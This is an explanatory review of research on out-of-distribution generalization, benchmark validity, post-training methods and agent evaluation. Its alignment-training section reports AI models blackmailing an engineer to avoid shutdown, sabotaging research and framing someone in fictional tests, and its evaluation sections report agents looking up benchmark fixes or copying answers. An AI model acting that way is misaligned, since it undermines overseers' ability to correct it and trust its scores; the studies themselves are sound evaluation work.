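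No method that relies on unlabelled inputs can work for every shift, because the inputs may look the same even when the relation between input and answer has changed. A developer who can afford even a few hundred OOD labels should collect them, and use agreement, which needs no labels, to decide where to look first.

### How noisy labels can reverse the line

A line with a negative slope is worse than no line, because a developer who picks the best ID model then gets one of the worst OOD models. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) produced this reversal by combining two common flaws in training data: wrong labels (label noise) and many input features that are irrelevant to the task (nuisance features).

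In one experiment, Sanyal and colleagues trained networks on Colored MNIST to decide whether a digit was below five. The digit's colour was a shortcut that worked less well in the OOD test. They mislabelled a share of the training images and trained each network until it fitted every label, including the wrong ones. Networks that did better ID also did better OOD when there was little label noise, but did worse OOD when there was more.

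The researchers found the same pattern in more than 400 models trained on satellite images whose region was a clue to the label. With a label-noise probability of 0.5, among models that fitted all the training labels, those with higher in-distribution accuracy tended to have lower out-of-distribution accuracy. Without noise, the relation was positive. It was also positive, though weaker, among models that had not fitted all the noisy labels, for example because training stopped early.

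The explanation is that no real feature of an image accounts for a wrong label, so a network can only fit it by memorising irrelevant details. ID, these details do little harm. When a shift changes many of them at once, their effects add up. Sanyal and colleagues prove a version of this for a linear classifier, which answers "yes" if the weighted total of its features is positive. Suppose the classifier uses k nuisance features, all with weight w. The shift moves each one by γ on average in the direction that lowers the total, with random variation of size σ. If C is the largest total that any "yes" example had before the shift, and kwγ is at least C, then for each of those examples:

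probability that the answer flips ≥ 1 − exp(−(kwγ − C)² / (2kσ²w²))

With w = 0.1 and γ, σ and C all equal to 1, each nuisance feature lowers the total by 0.1 on average. Twelve lower it by an average of 1.2, slightly more than needed to overturn a total of 1, but the formula guarantees only that the chance of a flip is at least 15%. With 20 nuisance features, the chance is at least 92%.

If the share of wrong labels stays the same, more data makes this worse because there are more wrong labels to memorise. In Sanyal and colleagues' simulations with noisy labels, larger training sets raised ID accuracy and lowered OOD accuracy. A noise probability of 0.5 is extreme, and the slope in the digit experiment changed sign only with a fair amount of noise, so these results show that a reversal can happen, but not that it often does. They still give a developer with noisy labels a reason to compare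 models on OOD data before training until every label fits.

### Do the benchmarks contain harmful shifts?

Reliance on shortcuts can raise ID accuracy and lower OOD accuracy, yet on many benchmarks the two rise together across models. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that the shift in most of these benchmarks leaves the shortcuts working, so the pattern doesn't show that shortcuts are rarely a problem.

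The argument is easiest to follow with two models that distinguish cows from camels. One uses the animal's shape and is right 80% of the time everywhere. The other uses the background, grass or sand, and is right 95% of the time on the training distribution. What the OOD test shows about them depends on how well the background predicts the animal there:

| The background is right in the OOD test | Shape model | Background model | Better model OOD |
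|---|---|---|---|
| 95% of the time | 80% | 95% | Background |
| 85% of the time | 80% | 85% | Background |
| 60% of the time | 80% | 60% | Shape |

In the first two rows, the model with the higher ID score also scores higher OOD, which looks like accuracy on the line. The background model scores lower only when the shortcut becomes less reliable than the shape. An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, gives a similar condition, that the shortcut's relation to the answer must reverse or become weak enough. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to expose reliance on shortcuts, and prove that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. They also examine leading OOD datasets, find that most still show accuracy on the line, and conclude that those datasets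 are misspecified for testing robustness to shortcuts.

*Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (Stanford HAI, 2025) gives a medical example of what such a test could miss. In one dataset, many X-rays of collapsed lungs also showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model that learned to look for tubes would do well at any hospital whose images also come mostly from treated patients, but it would fail on the untreated patients who need the diagnosis.

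Whether a test is misspecified depends on what it is used for. If the next hospital's images resemble those of the test hospital, including the tubes, the score is still a fair forecast of the model's accuracy there. It becomes misleading when someone cites it as evidence that the model recognises collapsed lungs. The absence of a line is not enough to make a test good, since random pixel noise also breaks the line. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change the circumstances around a task but not the task itself.

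### What an average can hide

Even if a benchmark as a whole shows the line, the shift may be harmful for some of its examples. Suppose three models take an OOD test of 100 images that fall into two groups:

| ID accuracy | Right in group A (60 images) | Right in group B (40 images) | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30 | 16 | 46 |
| 80% | 27 | 28 | 55 |
| 90% | 24 | 38 | 62 |

Overall, a better ID score goes with a better OOD score. In group A, which has most of the images, it goes with a worse one. A tester who knew about the groups could report them separately. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, devised an algorithm called OODSelect to search for such groups when nobody has labelled them:

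1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the ID data and measure their ID accuracy.
2. Record in a table which OOD examples each model gets right.
3. Choose the size of the subset, S.
4. Look for the S examples that make the correlation between ID accuracy and accuracy on the subset as low as possible.

Trying every subset would take far too long. The algorithm instead gives each example a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts all the weights gradually, with a penalty if they don't add up to S. There is no guarantee that a subset with a negative correlation exists. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues looked for the largest one with a correlation of −0.3 or lower:

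| OOD data | Correlation on all the data | Largest such subset |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from a new institution | 0.86 | 55,000 of 71,433 (77%) |
| Online comments about other groups of people | 0.98 | 25,000 of 52,823 (47%) |
| Tumour images, one hospital | 0.80 | 60,000 of 146,722 (41%) |
| Tumour images, another hospital | 0.99 | 35,000 of 129,838 (27%) |
| Wildlife photographs from a new location | 0.89 | 1,500 of 6,122 (25%) |
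| Sketches, after training on other styles | 0.81 | 250 of 3,929 (6%) |

The high correlations for tumour images are surprising because Miller and colleagues found hardly any relation on the same dataset. The results may differ because the two collections of models differ. A collection with many poor models will show a strong correlation, because those models do badly both in and out of distribution, even if in-distribution accuracy doesn't help choose among the good ones. For the first of the two hospitals, the rank correlation was only 0.48.

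The chest X-ray result is the most striking. The models had to say whether an image showed any abnormality, and on the selected 55,000 images the correlation was −0.60. (The paper's detailed results, which come with standard errors from 100 resamplings, give −0.46 with a standard error of 0.14.)

An obvious objection is that the algorithm chose those images precisely to produce this result. Better models get some images wrong that worse models get right, if only by luck, and a search through 71,433 images will find them. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues ran several controls:

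- **Separate models.** They used 60% of the models to choose the subset, 20% to tune the procedure and the remaining 20% to calculate the final correlation. A subset that reflected only the luck of particular models would not give a negative correlation for new ones.
- **Separate architectures.** The correlation changed in strength but stayed negative when the models used for selection and for testing came from different families of networks.
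- **Random subsets.** A random 55,000 images had a correlation of 0.84, so the size of the subset is not the cause.
- **The hardest images.** The 55,000 images that models most often got wrong also had a correlation of 0.84, so at that size difficulty is not the cause either.

The last control gives a less clear result for smaller subsets. The paper describes the correlation for the hardest images as near zero, but on the chest X-rays it ranged from −0.44 for the hardest 7,500 to strongly positive for the largest subsets. Selecting for difficulty alone can therefore produce a moderately negative correlation, though one much weaker than the −0.98 that OODSelect reached with 7,500 images.

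The controls are good evidence against luck, but not against errors in the labels. If an X-ray has the wrong label, a better model is more likely to give the true answer and be marked wrong. Testing on separate models can't detect this problem because they would show the same pattern, but checking a sample of the selected images by hand could.

The subset can also include examples on which better models do no worse. In the example with three models, group A could include 20 images that every model gets right. Those images don't affect the direction of the correlation, and the whole decline comes from the other 40. Similarly, the 55,000 X-rays may include many on which all the models do equally well, so the result does not mean that better models do worse on 77% of patients. A correlation also doesn't show how much accuracy falls.

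The selected X-rays differed from the rest in ways a doctor could recognise. For example, a category of pleural conditions (those of the lining around the lungs) made up 68% of the subset, compared with 61% of the full set. Most of the datasets have no such records, and the researchers' descriptions of the subsets, produced with language and vision models, were not reliable.

The abstract of the conference version says that accuracy on the line "can be" an artifact of combining different kinds of examples, and the evidence supports that wording. A developer can rely on the line to forecast average accuracy after a similar shift, but not accuracy for any particular group of patients or users.

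### Do language-model rankings carry over?

Outsiders seldom know what is ID for a general-purpose language model, so they can't draw the same kind of line. They can instead check whether the models that do best on one benchmark also do best on another. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) compared 61 models on 24 benchmarks covering language understanding, common sense, science, mathematics and medicine. Kendall's τ between the rankings on two benchmarks averaged 0.52, which means that two benchmarks put about 76% of pairs of models in the same order on average. Even between the two mathematics benchmarks, τ was only slightly higher, at 0.55.

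Zhang and colleagues suspected that some models had been trained more than others on some of the tasks. They therefore gave every model the same training before each test, an approach they call train-before-test. They fine-tuned each model on each benchmark's training examples for up to five passes, kept the version that did best on validation data, and scored it on the test. This produced 1,464 fine-tuned models, one for each model and benchmark pair.

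| | Tested as released | Tested after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Average Kendall's τ between benchmarks | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Pairs of models in the same order | 76% | 88% |
| τ between the two mathematics benchmarks | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Average τ between a set of factual questions (NQ-Open) and the other benchmarks | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| Variation in scores that one underlying factor explains | 70% | 86% |

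Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The fine-tuning doesn't seem to have created this agreement. Before this fine-tuning, Zhang and colleagues ranked the models by how well they predicted text written in 2025, after the models' release. For models without instruction training (which teaches a model to follow requests), this ranking had an average τ of 0.78 with the benchmark rankings made after fine-tuning. For instruction-trained models, the average was 0.51.

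Some of the agreement reflects the wide range of model sizes, from 70 million to 14 billion parameters. The one dominant factor rises with the amount of computation used in pretraining, and a model 200 times larger can be expected to score higher on nearly every test. Choosing between two models of similar size is harder. Zhang and colleagues also excluded six benchmarks because of anomalies during fine-tuning, such as more than a fifth of the models failing to improve, so the results describe tasks on which fine-tuning helps.

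Fine-tuning also changes what the test measures. Each model has just trained on examples from the same distribution as the test, so every score is an ID score. A model that learns one task well tends to learn others well, and Zhang and colleagues call this its potential. Comparing models after fine-tuning is right for a company that will fine-tune whichever model it picks, and it is relevant to models with public weights, since anyone can fine-tune those. A user who won't fine-tune the model needs the scores in the first column, even though they disagree with one another.

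Another way to predict an unfamiliar test is to estimate the abilities behind a model's known scores. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis, compares three statistical models for doing this:

- **Latent factor models**, which come from psychology, explain many test scores by a few hidden abilities plus measurement error. They ignore the size of the language model, so the main "ability" they find is largely a stand-in for size.
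- **Observational scaling laws** compress known benchmark scores into a few numbers and use these to predict performance on new tasks. They make no allowance for measurement error, so they also fit the quirks of the benchmarks they start from.
- **The structured capabilities model**, which Kearns proposes, combines the two. Size influences a set of hidden abilities, and the abilities determine the scores, apart from measurement error.

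Kearns fitted all three to results from a public leaderboard of language models. The structured model predicted scores on tasks left out of the fitting more accurately than the observational scaling laws did, and it no longer had a dominant factor that merely tracked size.

Both Kearns and Zhang's team find that size accounts for much of the difference between models. Zhang and colleagues think the rest may mostly reflect which tasks a model practised, since much of it disappears after equal practice, whereas Kearns treats part of it as distinct abilities. This disagreement matters for prediction because an ability should carry over to new tasks that require it, while practice at one benchmark may not. Kearns's better predictions are some evidence for distinct abilities, but the left-out tasks came from the same collection of difficult written problems, BIG-Bench Hard, as the tasks used to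 estimate those abilities. A stricter test would leave out a whole collection, as Fomin did with datasets of malicious prompts.

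## Do training gains carry over to new structures?

The line relating ID and OOD accuracy describes a trend across many models. A developer who has trained a single model further and seen its score on the training tasks rise wants to know whether it has also improved on tasks with a different structure. Further training sometimes improves a model's performance on those tasks and sometimes makes it much worse.

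### Two training methods

Developers adapt pretrained language models in a stage known as post-training, for which they mainly use two methods.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce reference answers. If x is a question and y₁, y₂, … are the tokens (words or pieces of words) of the reference answer, training lowers the loss

L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

A token adds 0.69 to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 0.5, and 0.11 if the model gave it a probability of 0.9. A different answer that is equally correct earns no credit.

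In reinforcement learning (RL) with checkable rewards, the model writes its own answers and a program checks them. A common version, Group Relative Policy Optimization, samples several answers to each question and compares each reward with the group's average. Suppose two of eight answers are right and get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer gets a weight of (1 − 0.25)/0.43 = 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes answers with positive weights more likely and the others less likely. The program doesn't check how the model reached an answer, so any method that works can earn the reward.

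### Does fine-tuning only memorise?

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, compared supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on two tasks whose rules they could change. In a card game, the model had to combine four card values into a formula that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, training used compass directions such as "northeast", and the test used relative directions such as "left" and "slightly right". Each test prompt stated the new rule. Both methods started from the same 11-billion-parameter Llama model, which had already undergone some fine-tuning.

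| Test with the changed rule | Before | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards described in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards shown in an image | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation in text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation with images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The card scores count solved games, and the navigation scores count correct individual steps. RL raised all four scores and SFT lowered them all, though RL's gains in the card game were only three or four points. RL also needed the initial fine-tuning, which taught the model to write its answers in a stable format.

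A model that picked moves at random would probably get more than 1.3% of navigation steps right, so a loss of navigational skill can't fully explain that score. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) looked for another explanation using the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Their models learned Sokoban with the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right", but the test prompt required 1, 2, 3 and 4 instead. Success rose briefly during fine-tuning and then fell to almost zero, as did the share of replies using the permitted symbols.

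The researchers then built a fake test whose prompt asked for numbers but whose scoring program accepted only the old words. The fine-tuned models did nearly as well on it as on the original task. They could still solve the puzzles but were ignoring the changed instruction. In training, the instruction had been the same in every example, so it had never affected the right answer.

To fix this, Lin and colleagues varied the instruction in every training example, drawing four random words to stand for the four moves and explaining them in the prompt. The fine-tuned models then followed new commands much better and failed the fake test. Varied prompts alone did not prepare the models for harder puzzles, such as larger grids with more boxes, but adding worked reasoning to the reference answers helped. Models trained with both changes matched or beat those trained with RL on these tasks.

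How well a model generalizes from information can also depend on whether it was fine-tuned on that information or given it in the prompt. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on sentences that gave an invented celebrity's name and then a description. When given the description and asked for the name, the fine-tuned model was almost always wrong, whereas the model was almost always right when it had the same sentences in its prompt instead. The researchers then had a model write reversals and other inferences from the training sentences. After they added these to the fine-tuning data, the fine-tuned model scored similarly high.

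Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, argue that earlier comparisons gave SFT too little data. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and tested it on twelve other kinds of reasoning task, where RL raised its average score from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT with one correct answer per problem did about as well as RL on mathematics but worse on the other tasks. RL, however, had used eight attempts at each problem. Hou and colleagues therefore enlarged the fine-tuning data in steps:

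- With as many correct answers as RL had produced (about 39,000), SFT came close to RL on the other tasks.
- With about 98,000 incorrect attempts added, it did about as well as RL. The incorrect attempts may have helped because many of their steps were sound.
- With the same total drawn from two sources, 90% from the RL-trained model and 10% from a larger one, it did better than RL.

They explain this by the range of solution methods that the training data covered. They had a language model label the methods in the training answers, which produced a list of 138. A few were very common and most were rare, and larger datasets contained more of the rare ones. As the dataset grew, the fine-tuned models used rare methods more often on the new tasks and solved more questions with them.

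Part of the gain on the other tasks may come from learning the expected answer format. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question, the original model scored 9.2% and the RL-trained one 45.7%. A model fine-tuned on one answer per problem from the larger model scored 1.1%, far below what guessing would score, so the scoring program probably couldn't parse many of its answers. MMLU-Pro accounts for about three of the ten points that RL added to the average.

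Together, these experiments attribute most of the difference to the training data, but they don't show that a developer can do without RL. Lin and colleagues took their worked reasoning from a model already trained with RL on the same tasks, and an RL-trained model wrote most of the answers in Hou and colleagues' best mixture. RL generates varied answers during training, while a developer who uses SFT needs another source for them.

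### Separate skills and combined tasks

Training and checking skills one at a time is often easier than building long tasks that combine them. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model trained on the skills separately can then combine them.

They describe each task as a dependency graph. Every use of a skill is a node, and an arrow runs from one node to another if the second needs the first one's result. The shape of the graph gives three levels of difficulty:

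| Level | Shape of the task | Example | Added difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Single-skill chain | One skill, repeated | Insert several numbers into a list | Staying correct over many steps |
| 2. Multi-skill chain | Different skills in sequence | Insert and delete numbers in a mixed order | Switching between skills |
| 3. Branch-merge graph | Separate branches that later join | Split a list into halves, summarise each, and combine the summaries | Retrieving and combining results from earlier branches |

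For the first two levels, He and colleagues used five ways of storing data, including lists and search trees. A separate-skill task is a single operation, such as inserting 4 at position 2 of [1, 2, 3] (counting from 0), which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. In a combined task, the model must also delete the item at position 0 and insert 5 at position 1, and it gives only the final list, [2, 5, 4, 3].

The researchers used RL to train one copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on separate skills and another on combined tasks, with the same number of training steps. Training problems had lengths of 5 to 10, and test problems had lengths up to 30. For a combined task, the length is both the size of the starting list and the number of operations, so the longest test problems had larger lists and longer chains of operations than any in training.

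Training on separate skills usually improved those skills but did little for combined tasks, while training on combined tasks improved both. The contrast was sharpest at the third level, where every version of the model handled the separate skills almost perfectly. On combined tasks, the accuracy of the model trained on separate skills soon fell to nearly zero as problems got longer. The model trained on combined tasks did much better, although its accuracy also dropped steeply. Two models from other families showed the same pattern at the second level.

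Part of the reason is that errors compound. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets all T steps right with probability p^T:

| Accuracy per step | 10 steps all right | 30 steps all right |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 21% |
| 99% | 90% | 74% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 97% |

A test of single steps would barely distinguish the first two models, but on 30-step tasks one is more than three times as likely to succeed as the other. By the same arithmetic, even a small improvement in each skill should greatly improve performance on long tasks. Training the skills separately mostly failed to produce that gain, which suggests that a step inside a long task differs from the same step practised alone.

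He and colleagues express both effects in one bound:

probability of failing the combined task ≤ C × (error rate on separate skills)

To find C, take each situation that can arise in a combined task, and divide the average number of times it arises per task by its share of the separate-skill training data. C is the largest of these ratios. If training covers the situations in exactly the proportions in which they arise, C equals the number of steps, so a 1% error rate and 30 steps give a bound of 30%. (The table's exact figure for independent errors is 26%.)

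The bound is much weaker when coverage is poor. Suppose deletions from a tree that several insertions have made lopsided make up 0.1% of the separate-skill data but occur once in every combined task. C is then 1/0.001 = 1,000. A model that fails only on these deletions has an error rate of 0.1% on separate skills but fails every combined task. At the third level, separate-skill data can't cover some situations at all, because a model that practises one operation at a time never has to choose which branch to work on next.

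Transfer from combined tasks to separate-skill tasks doesn't have this problem. A model that completes a combined task has normally got the first step right, and the first step is a separate-skill task. If a wrong first step ruins the result, the error rate on first steps can't exceed the error rate on combined tasks.

The comparison does give combined training one advantage. Each combined example contains 5 to 10 operations, so that model practised more operations in the same number of training steps. He and colleagues found a similar asymmetry in a small experiment with software tools, using 300 training examples for each version. But the tool calls run in parallel, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model can pass one tool's output to the next.

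Combined training helped with lopsided trees and with graphs denser or sparser than those in training, but it brought only modest gains on tasks that needed a new skill, such as working in two dimensions.

How much coverage matters also depends on the kind of reasoning. In *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model from scratch on invented stories about people and objects, then trained it further with RL on stories from different ranges of length and clutter. On stories outside the RL range, the model kept about 50% to 70% of its gains in tracking events forward, inferring rules and drawing analogies, but it was on average worse than before RL at working backwards to a missing event.

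### A strategy that disappears after the shift

Training can also teach a model a good method that it stops using when the problem changes. Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct the code of a function and an output, and asked for several inputs that would produce that output. One function, for example, replaces each digit of a string with its difference from the next digit, and the last digit with its difference from the first. To get "22", a model can work out that the two digits must differ by 2 and write down 20, 31 and 42. Pang and Wang call this derivation, and contrast it with enumeration, which is guessing whole strings and checking each one.

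RL training used 18 functions, outputs of 4 to 6 digits and two answers per question. On six new functions with the same output lengths and number of answers, the model scored about 91% and used derivation 85% of the time. Its score also stayed above 80% when questions required more answers. Accuracy fell to 6% on the hardest test, which used functions whose input and output differ in length. The model used derivation in fewer than half of its replies on that test, and in most failures it looped through guesses until it reached its length limit.

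The remedy was to make half the training tasks functions with only one possible input for each output. These tasks are less like the test, which asks for several answers, and Pang and Wang found no sign that they were harder overall. But guessing hardly ever works on them, since only one of the million six-digit strings is right, so RL rewards derivation more clearly. The averages over three runs on the hardest test were:

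| Training tasks | Accuracy | Replies that used derivation |
|---|---|---|
| Several possible inputs | 5.3% | 48.3% |
| Half with several, half with one | 21.7% | 93.3% |

Both versions scored 91% to 92% on the in-distribution test, so a developer could not have used it to choose between them. Reading the models' reasoning on harder problems would have helped more. Adding more functions with several possible inputs did not have the same effect, so greater variety is an unlikely explanation.

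The model used derivation in 93% of replies but still got most of the hardest problems wrong. When Pang and Wang raised the share of one-answer tasks to three-quarters, derivation became more common, but accuracy fell. The model made more arithmetic errors and sometimes gave too few answers. They also chose the base model deliberately, because Llama-3.1-8B reached only 27.1% in distribution after the same training, while Qwen3-4B reached 97.8% almost immediately, leaving little to study. The experiment therefore shows that RL does not always teach transferable methods, but it gives no estimate of how often RL fails to do so.

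### Hiding what a subproblem does not need

Models trained on separate skills failed at the long tasks, but such tasks become easier if each step looks the same in a long problem as in a short one. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, achieved this by limiting what the model has in context. An ordinary model that reasons step by step keeps everything it has written so far in context. A recursive model opens an empty context for each subproblem, solves it there, and passes only the answer back.

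In the problem add(square(double(2)), 1), each step keeps only the last digit of its result. A recursive model delegates square(double(2)) and gets back 6, because double(2) is 4 and the square of 4 is 16. It then has to solve only add(6, 1), while the ordinary model still has all the earlier work in its context when it does the addition.

Yang and colleagues trained small transformers of both kinds on the same calculations, up to a limit of 595 tokens of working, and tested them on longer ones:

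| Length of the working, as a multiple of the training limit | Recursive model | Ordinary model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 | 99.3% | 79.0% |
| 1.5 to 2 | 99.6% | 14.2% |
| 3 to 5 | 92.4% | 10.1% |
| More than 5 | 76.4% | 9.7% |

The ordinary model ends up about as accurate as guessing one of ten digits at random. The recursive model's accuracy drops on the longest calculations, where some subproblems are longer than any in training.

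The ordinary model can represent the correct rule, and Yang and colleagues prove that it needs only slightly more machinery to do so. But the full text also contains shortcuts. In one experiment, they arranged the training data so that a number from deep inside the calculation always equalled the final answer. Both models scored 100% in distribution. When they broke this link, the ordinary model scored 7.0% and gave the planted number 92.7% of the time. The recursive model, which had no access to that number, scored 87.3%.

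This seems at odds with He and colleagues' finding, since the recursive model also trains on one piece at a time. But its pieces include the steps that delegate subproblems and use the answers, and the model also works on isolated pieces during the test. A long calculation therefore consists mostly of situations that training has covered. The method depends on knowing where each subproblem begins and ends, which the training data marked here. If a step needs information from outside its own context, hiding the rest would remove that information along with the shortcuts.

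### Alignment training

The same question arises when developers train a model to behave well and test it for misconduct. The score then measures a propensity, and developers want the good behaviour to carry over to situations that nobody thought to test.

In 2025, Anthropic published tests that put AI models in fictional dilemmas where they could pursue a goal by unethical means, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) reports Anthropic's attempts to reduce this behaviour. The researchers mostly fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4, whose initial training took place before the tests were published, and measured how often it misbehaved in three such dilemmas (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime).

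| Added training data | Amount | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also explains its values | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More of the same, with explanations | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma of their own | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

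Good examples without reasons helped surprisingly little, even though they closely resembled the test. Explanations helped much more. The advice data had only about 1/28 as much text as the largest set of dilemmas but did just as well, even though a person faces the choice in those conversations and the AI only discusses it.

Training on dilemmas like those in the test lowered the rate measured on that test but did not reduce misconduct in separate automated audits. A low rate after such training is close to an in-distribution score, and Kutasov and colleagues call the method risky because it makes the test less useful for finding remaining problems. The model trained on advice did best in an older version of the audit, ahead of models trained on 30 million or 85 million tokens of dilemmas.

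Anthropic's released models fit this pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on artificial dilemmas and had a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations far from that training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on those dilemmas. The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison of versions of Sonnet 4 is better evidence.

It is harder to say how much of the wider improvement came from reasons, because the advice data differed from the dilemmas in its situations as well as its explanations. One control suggests that the content of the replies mattered. Claude rewrote each reply in the advice data to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave and why. Without that step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19% instead of about 1%, although the situations were the same.

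Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well, none of which resembled the tests. In a separate experiment, this kind of training reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The improvement from such documents persisted through later reinforcement learning.

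## From a test score to a claim about deployment

A developer can hold out the right property, check the split, see a training gain carry over to it, and still have only a test score. Suppose a coding agent fixes 70% of the bugs in a benchmark, and its vendor tells a software company that it will fix about 70% of the bugs that customers report. That forecast depends on five assumptions:

| Assumption | If it is false, the score may be too high because | Or too low because |
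|---|---|---|
| The test measures the intended capability | the agent found the answers online or changed the scoring program | the answer key is wrong or the grader is too strict |
| Elicitation was strong enough | the testers tuned the prompts more carefully than the company will | the agent refused some tasks, or its prompts and tools suited it badly |
| Tools and budget match | the test allowed tools or repeated attempts that the company won't | the test stopped the agent after an hour and the company won't |
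| The tasks cover the intended use | the test left out vague bug reports and very old code | the test left out easy, routine bugs |
| Users and surroundings do not change the outcome | customers mislead the agent, or nobody notices its mistakes | programmers correct the agent's mistakes |

Elicitation is the prompting, tools, fine-tuning and repeated attempts that testers use to bring out a model's full capability. If a company is 90% sure of each of five independent assumptions, it can be only 59% sure that all of them hold. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out, so that the forecast is right by luck and fixing one of the errors makes it wrong.

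Whether it is worse for a score to be too high or too low depends on the claim. A company buying the agent should worry mainly about scores that are too high, while a developer who wants to show that a model can't do something dangerous should worry about scores that are too low.

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of benchmark scores that overstate an agent's ability and scores that understate it. On SWE-Bench, a benchmark of bugs from real software projects, some agents looked up the project's later history, which contained the fix. Web-browsing agents found a benchmark's answers in a public repository and copied them. By contrast, a scoring bug in the HCAST benchmark made one model's performance look 16% worse than it was. Researchers raised performance on a cybersecurity test by 10% by installing missing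 software packages, and better tools and prompts improved results on SWE-Bench by as much as 20%.

Readers of published scores often can't check whether the tests used the same tools and settings as they do. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of model, benchmark and metric combinations, the reports left out at least one basic detail needed to reproduce the result, such as a prompt or a generation setting. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. When several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold about half the time.

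### What agent logs reveal

An agent's log records what it received, what it did at each step and how the grader scored it. Kirgis and colleagues use τ-Bench Airline to show what a log can add. In this benchmark, an agent working as an airline's customer service representative talks to a simulated customer, looks up and changes bookings in a database, and has to follow a policy document. The usual measure is the probability that the agent succeeds in all five attempts at a task, so an agent that succeeds 80% of the time on every task scores only 33%.

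The researchers searched the logs of 13 agents for tasks that almost every agent failed, or that better agents failed more often than worse ones. They gave language models the full logs and the answer key, asked whether each failure was the agent's fault, and checked the models' judgments by hand. They concluded that 25 of the 50 tasks were flawed. In nine, the answer key contradicted the airline's policy, so an agent that followed the policy failed. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading.

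When the researchers removed the 25 tasks they judged flawed, the agents' average score rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, which means the agents had averaged only 1.6% on those tasks. Removing tasks that agents fail will raise any score, so the result depends on whether those tasks really were flawed. A separate check by a team at Amazon supports most of these judgements, since it flagged 24 tasks, including 20 of the 25. The two language models flagged 35 and 33 tasks, so relying on them alone would probably have removed some sound ones.

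The logs also show how users can change the outcome. In 13 of the 25 sound tasks, the simulated customer pushes for an exception to the policy, such as a refund the airline doesn't owe. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same overall score, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to grant the exception. Thirteen tasks are too few for a precise comparison, but the difference would matter to an airline with persistent customers.

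A plain list of passes and failures also treats all failures alike, so a coding agent gets zero whether it makes a typing error or deletes part of the project. Kirgis and colleagues accept that language models make mistakes when they label logs, and recommend checking their labels against human ones on logs that weren't used to write the instructions. How accurate the labels need to be depends on their purpose. To find out whether an agent ever deletes a database, testers mainly need to avoid missing cases, because people can check the few that the search finds. To estimate how much a behavior lowers an agent's success rate, they also need to limit false alarms.

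### Evidence from ordinary work

Even a sound test may leave out much of what an employer cares about. Kirgis and colleagues cite a study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which found that software project maintainers would reject about half of the SWE-Bench solutions that passed the tests. Many of the problems were with readability, code quality and the project's own standards. If the same were true of the agent that fixes 70% of a benchmark's bugs, the company could use its fixes without further work for only about 35% of the bugs.

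Researchers at Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, tested six models on 11 realistic tasks based on the researchers' own jobs, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports the October results. Graders applied the standards they use for employees, and the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

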